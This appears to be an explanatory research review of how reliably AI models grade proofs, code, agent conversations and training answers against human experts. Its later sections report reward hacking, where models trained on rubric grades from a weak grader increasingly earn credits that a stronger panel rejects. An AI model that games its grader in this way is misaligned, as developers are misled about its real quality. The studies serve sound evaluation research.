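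A model can be asked to check the reasoning as well as the answer, but showing it the correct answer doesn't seem to help it catch errors in solutions that reach that answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's own answer was wrong. On the 24 solutions with an error but a correct answer, the share fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3).

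A wrong reference answer makes this check even worse. The researchers told seven of the models that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. The models then flagged errors 39 percentage points less often than when they had no reference answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had previously found the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution. Real reference answers can cause the same problem, since Yeadon and colleagues judged them wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

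## Graders in working use

In *Reliability without Validity*, the kappa between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reference labels ranged from 0.51 to 0.90 across three benchmarks. The answers change again in working use. Contestants submit hundreds of pages, agents take actions that no test covered, and a model in training adapts to the grader. Studies of graders in use can reveal errors that never appear on a tidy test set. But the answers, their authors and the human standard often change together, so it is harder to tell which of them affected agreement.

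### Research-level proofs and a million lines of code

The Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, asked for proofs of eight unpublished results and two open conjectures about mathematical constants. One problem was to prove that an infinite continued fraction equals 6/(3 − π). Anyone can check such a formula numerically, but proving it may take unusual mathematics. Participants sent 228 submissions, all or most of which used AI, with a total of 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code.

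Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, analyse 137 submissions on the eight proved results. Human reviewers rated each proof, and any accompanying code, as correct, partial or having major issues. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then did the same, first from the submission alone and then with a structured pipeline.

Ordinary software first runs the Python scripts, builds any code in Lean (a language for machine-checked proofs) and records the results. The model then summarizes the proof and the code separately, lists the problems in each, and compares the two summaries. It gives its verdicts with both these notes and the submission in view. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted the summaries against the verdict budget. The table pools the results from the three graders.

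| | Proofs: alone | Proofs: pipeline | Code: alone | Code: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as reviewers | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Grader more lenient | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Grader stricter | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Wrongly rated correct | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Agreement from always giving the commonest verdict | 39.4% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |

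Without the pipeline, the graders did no better on code than a grader that always answered "partial". With it, all three beat that baseline: agreement was 58.3% for Luna, 60.0% for Sonnet and 71.7% for Haiku. The share of flawed code they rated correct fell from about 30% to 15%.

A simple rule that accepted only submissions with Lean code and no placeholders for unproved statements would have done nearly as well on flawed code. About 43 submissions met this rule. The reviewers rated 25 of them correct and rated no other submissions correct. The rule would have accepted all the correct code and about 18 of the 95 flawed submissions, or 19%. This comparison probably overstates how well the rule works, because the rule was drawn from the same data. But the pipeline's first step lists those placeholders, so some of the improvement may come from that list and not from the AI summaries. Sorani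 and colleagues did not test the steps separately.

On proofs, the pipeline mainly made the graders stricter, and their agreement with the reviewers fell for all three models. Across 411 verdicts, it reduced the number of flawed proofs rated correct from 29 to 20, but raised the number of correct proofs rated lower from 46 to 58. This is a poor tradeoff if experts will read every proof that passes, since they can catch the flawed ones but will never see the correct proofs that the grader rejected. Requiring a unanimous verdict from several graders similarly passes fewer flawed proofs but rejects more correct ones.

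The comparison with and without the pipeline is close to a controlled experiment because the submissions and models stayed the same. Comparisons between kinds of submission are much weaker. For example, submissions without code had the highest share of correct proofs, but 15 of those 17 came from two participants. Participants also chose their own problems and tools, so a tool's success rate partly reflects who used it and on which problems.

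### When AI helps to set the human standard

The human verdicts in the Ramanujan Challenge were not independent of AI. For proofs and for code other than Lean, the reviewers read summaries by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and paid special attention to the problems listed there. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check parts of the submissions. The reviewers still evaluated the proofs and code in full themselves, but each part had only one reviewer, so the verdicts can't be compared with a second reviewer's.

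This could make the pipeline look better than it is. If a summary reports an error that isn't there and both the reviewer and the grader believe it, they will agree on a wrong verdict. The graders and reviewers used separate summaries, but both sets were produced by the same procedure and could easily share mistakes. The results for proofs are somewhat reassuring, because agreement fell with the pipeline, while shared mistakes should have raised it. On code, agreement rose, and shared mistakes remain a possible explanation. They matter less for Lean, which a separate expert reviewed without the summaries.

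Evidence from a more subjective task suggests that such influence can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled quotations with or without suggestions from GPT-4. With suggestions, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three annotators rose by at least 40%. All five annotators were also more likely to agree with each other when the suggested labels were already filled in. AI assistance can therefore raise both grader-expert and expert-expert agreement without making anyone more accurate.

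Mathematicians checking a proof may resist a bad suggestion better than people interpreting a quotation, because they can work through the disputed step. But neither the Ramanujan study nor ProofBench, whose markers could also consult an AI judgement, measured this. Having a second expert mark a few dozen of the same submissions without AI notes would give a direct estimate of how much the notes influence the marks.

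### A consistent grader that was usually wrong about failures

A grader's consistency is easier to measure than its accuracy because measuring it requires no expert. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows that the two can differ widely. The study uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents' actions change a database, so researchers can check exactly what the agents did, although this work is not technical reasoning.

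GPT-4.1 mini graded 2,160 conversations from their transcripts. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key. When the grader judged a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed.

The published counts imply that the grader passed about 96% of conversations. Passing every conversation would have produced 53.4% agreement with the benchmark, so the grader's kappa was only about 0.07. The high pass rate also makes the consistency figure less impressive, because two runs that each passed a random 95% of conversations would agree about 90% of the time.

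The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. Im also tested a stronger grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rule that uses no model. The rule checks whether a task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking that the airline's policy doesn't let them cancel. If the agent cancels it anyway, the rule marks the conversation as a failure, however well it reads.

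The agreement figures below are for judgments of whether the agent handled the request correctly. Im weighted them to represent all 2,160 conversations. The graders had full transcripts.

| Method | Same verdict as people | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
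| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 11 | 0 |

The rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key called for no change and people judged the agent's decision wrong. The rule's overall agreement of 76.6% is better evidence, but it depends on knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the graders did not have that information. The rule also cannot check whether an expected change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people judged the agent's decision about changing the database wrong, and in 25 of those 29 the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

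Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it much stricter but no more accurate. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but marked most of the fully correct conversations as failures. Unlike a marking scheme, a policy leaves the grader to work out how the rules apply to a particular case. The two human annotators also found the policy hard to apply. Their kappa was only 0.31 after they discussed their criteria and judged compliance again.

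Graders can do much better on agents' work when they have specific questions to answer. *ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks such as writing a note or editing a file, and its grader decides whether short statements about the result are true. On 278 decisions, it agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time (kappa 0.75). The annotators, who did not see its verdicts, agreed with 186 of its 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails, so its passes were more reliable than its fails. The tasks and graders differ too much from Im's to isolate the effect of the questions, but the results show that 56.2% is not a typical figure for agents in general.

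### Grading each step during training

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The grader's mistakes then affect what the model learns as well as its reported score.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems with a rubric for each problem. The grader, GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether a solution satisfied each rubric item and which step the item concerned. Training rewarded or penalized that step so that good and bad steps would not get the same reward. A correct final answer earned a separate reward. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, a model that checked each step judged 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers to be wrong.

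The method worked better than giving the whole solution one rubric score. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with step-wise rewards and 69.0% with whole-solution rewards. On one contest, the model got stuck repeating or rechecking its work in 26.5% of solutions with step-wise rewards and 48.1% with whole-solution rewards. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher rate to a rubric score that rewards visible effort. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model got stuck even more often, in 56.8% of solutions by the same measure.

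To check the grader, two of the paper's authors marked 664 rubric items from 100 solutions produced during training. The grader agreed with them on 89.3% of the items, for a kappa of 0.76. When the grader and the human markers both linked an item to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. The grader's verdicts on the items agreed 98.3% of the time across repeated runs. GPT-4.1 mini had nearly the same consistency on the customer-service conversations but was far less accurate.

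The check uses real solutions from training, so it is more relevant than a separate validation set. But it combines ten solutions from each of ten points in training into one figure, which would be about 89% even if agreement had fallen steadily from 95% to 84%.

### Why agreement can fall during training

A grader's agreement with experts can fall even if the grader doesn't change. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 30 good and 70 bad, and the grader passes all the good ones and 7 of the bad ones. It agrees with experts on 93 answers, for a kappa of 0.84. If training then makes the kinds of answer that passed more common until only those remain, in the same proportions as among the 37 that passed, about 81 of every 100 answers will be good and 19 bad. The grader will pass them all, so agreement will fall to 81% and kappa to 0.

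The model in this example still improves. But if the bad answers that pass are easier to learn or score higher than the good ones, training can favour answers the grader scores highly over correct ones.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured such a change on medical and science questions. They trained copies of one model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, which played no part in the training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular checks, the researchers calculated the share of rubric items the training grader had just begun to credit that all three panel models rejected.

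| Subject | Training grader | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The last column covers only items whose verdict had just changed, so it is not an overall error rate. These items probably include many doubtful cases, which may be why the column starts at 39% in medicine, although GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all items before training. The rise is the important result, and it also appeared when the researchers trained larger models on the medical questions. Training produced more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds, so examining the grader's early mistakes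 could have given some warning.

The panel is only a substitute for experts. Its members had macro F1 scores of 79% to 81% against human graders, which is about as well as people agree with each other on similar benchmarks. HealthBench, a separate test, supports the panel's results. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

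Even when training used a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, models judging the answers without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less factually correct. A grader can apply every criterion as an expert would and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar disagreement between GPT-4o-mini, which provided the training reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both graded the same answers to test questions every 20 training steps. On medical questions, the scores they gave rose at first. Sonnet's then peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the score Sonnet gave fell about 22 points from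 its peak.

Fixed leniency can't explain these results, because if GPT-4o-mini always scored answers 30 points higher than Sonnet, the two scores would rise and fall together. But Sonnet's own errors could have changed as the answers changed, and no expert marked the answers to rule that out. Omitting about half of each rubric's criteria, chosen at random at every training step, reduced the average gap late in training from 37 to 30 points in science, but only from 40 to 38 in medicine.

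In mathematics, a grader that did better on a fixed test was worse to train with. Huang and colleagues further trained a small grader model that reviewed their rule-based checker's rejections, raising the grader's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But when they used the improved grader as a reward, its scores diverged sharply from GPT-4o's after about 450 training iterations. The model trained with it reached at best 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original grader. The scores of another grader, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

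All three studies that followed graders through training compared them with other models. The labels collected by Xie and colleagues could provide a first test against people, because they record which point in training each solution came from. Comparing the first 332 items with the last 332 could probably detect a fall in agreement of about 7 points. If errors cluster within solutions, the fall would have to be somewhat larger to be detected.
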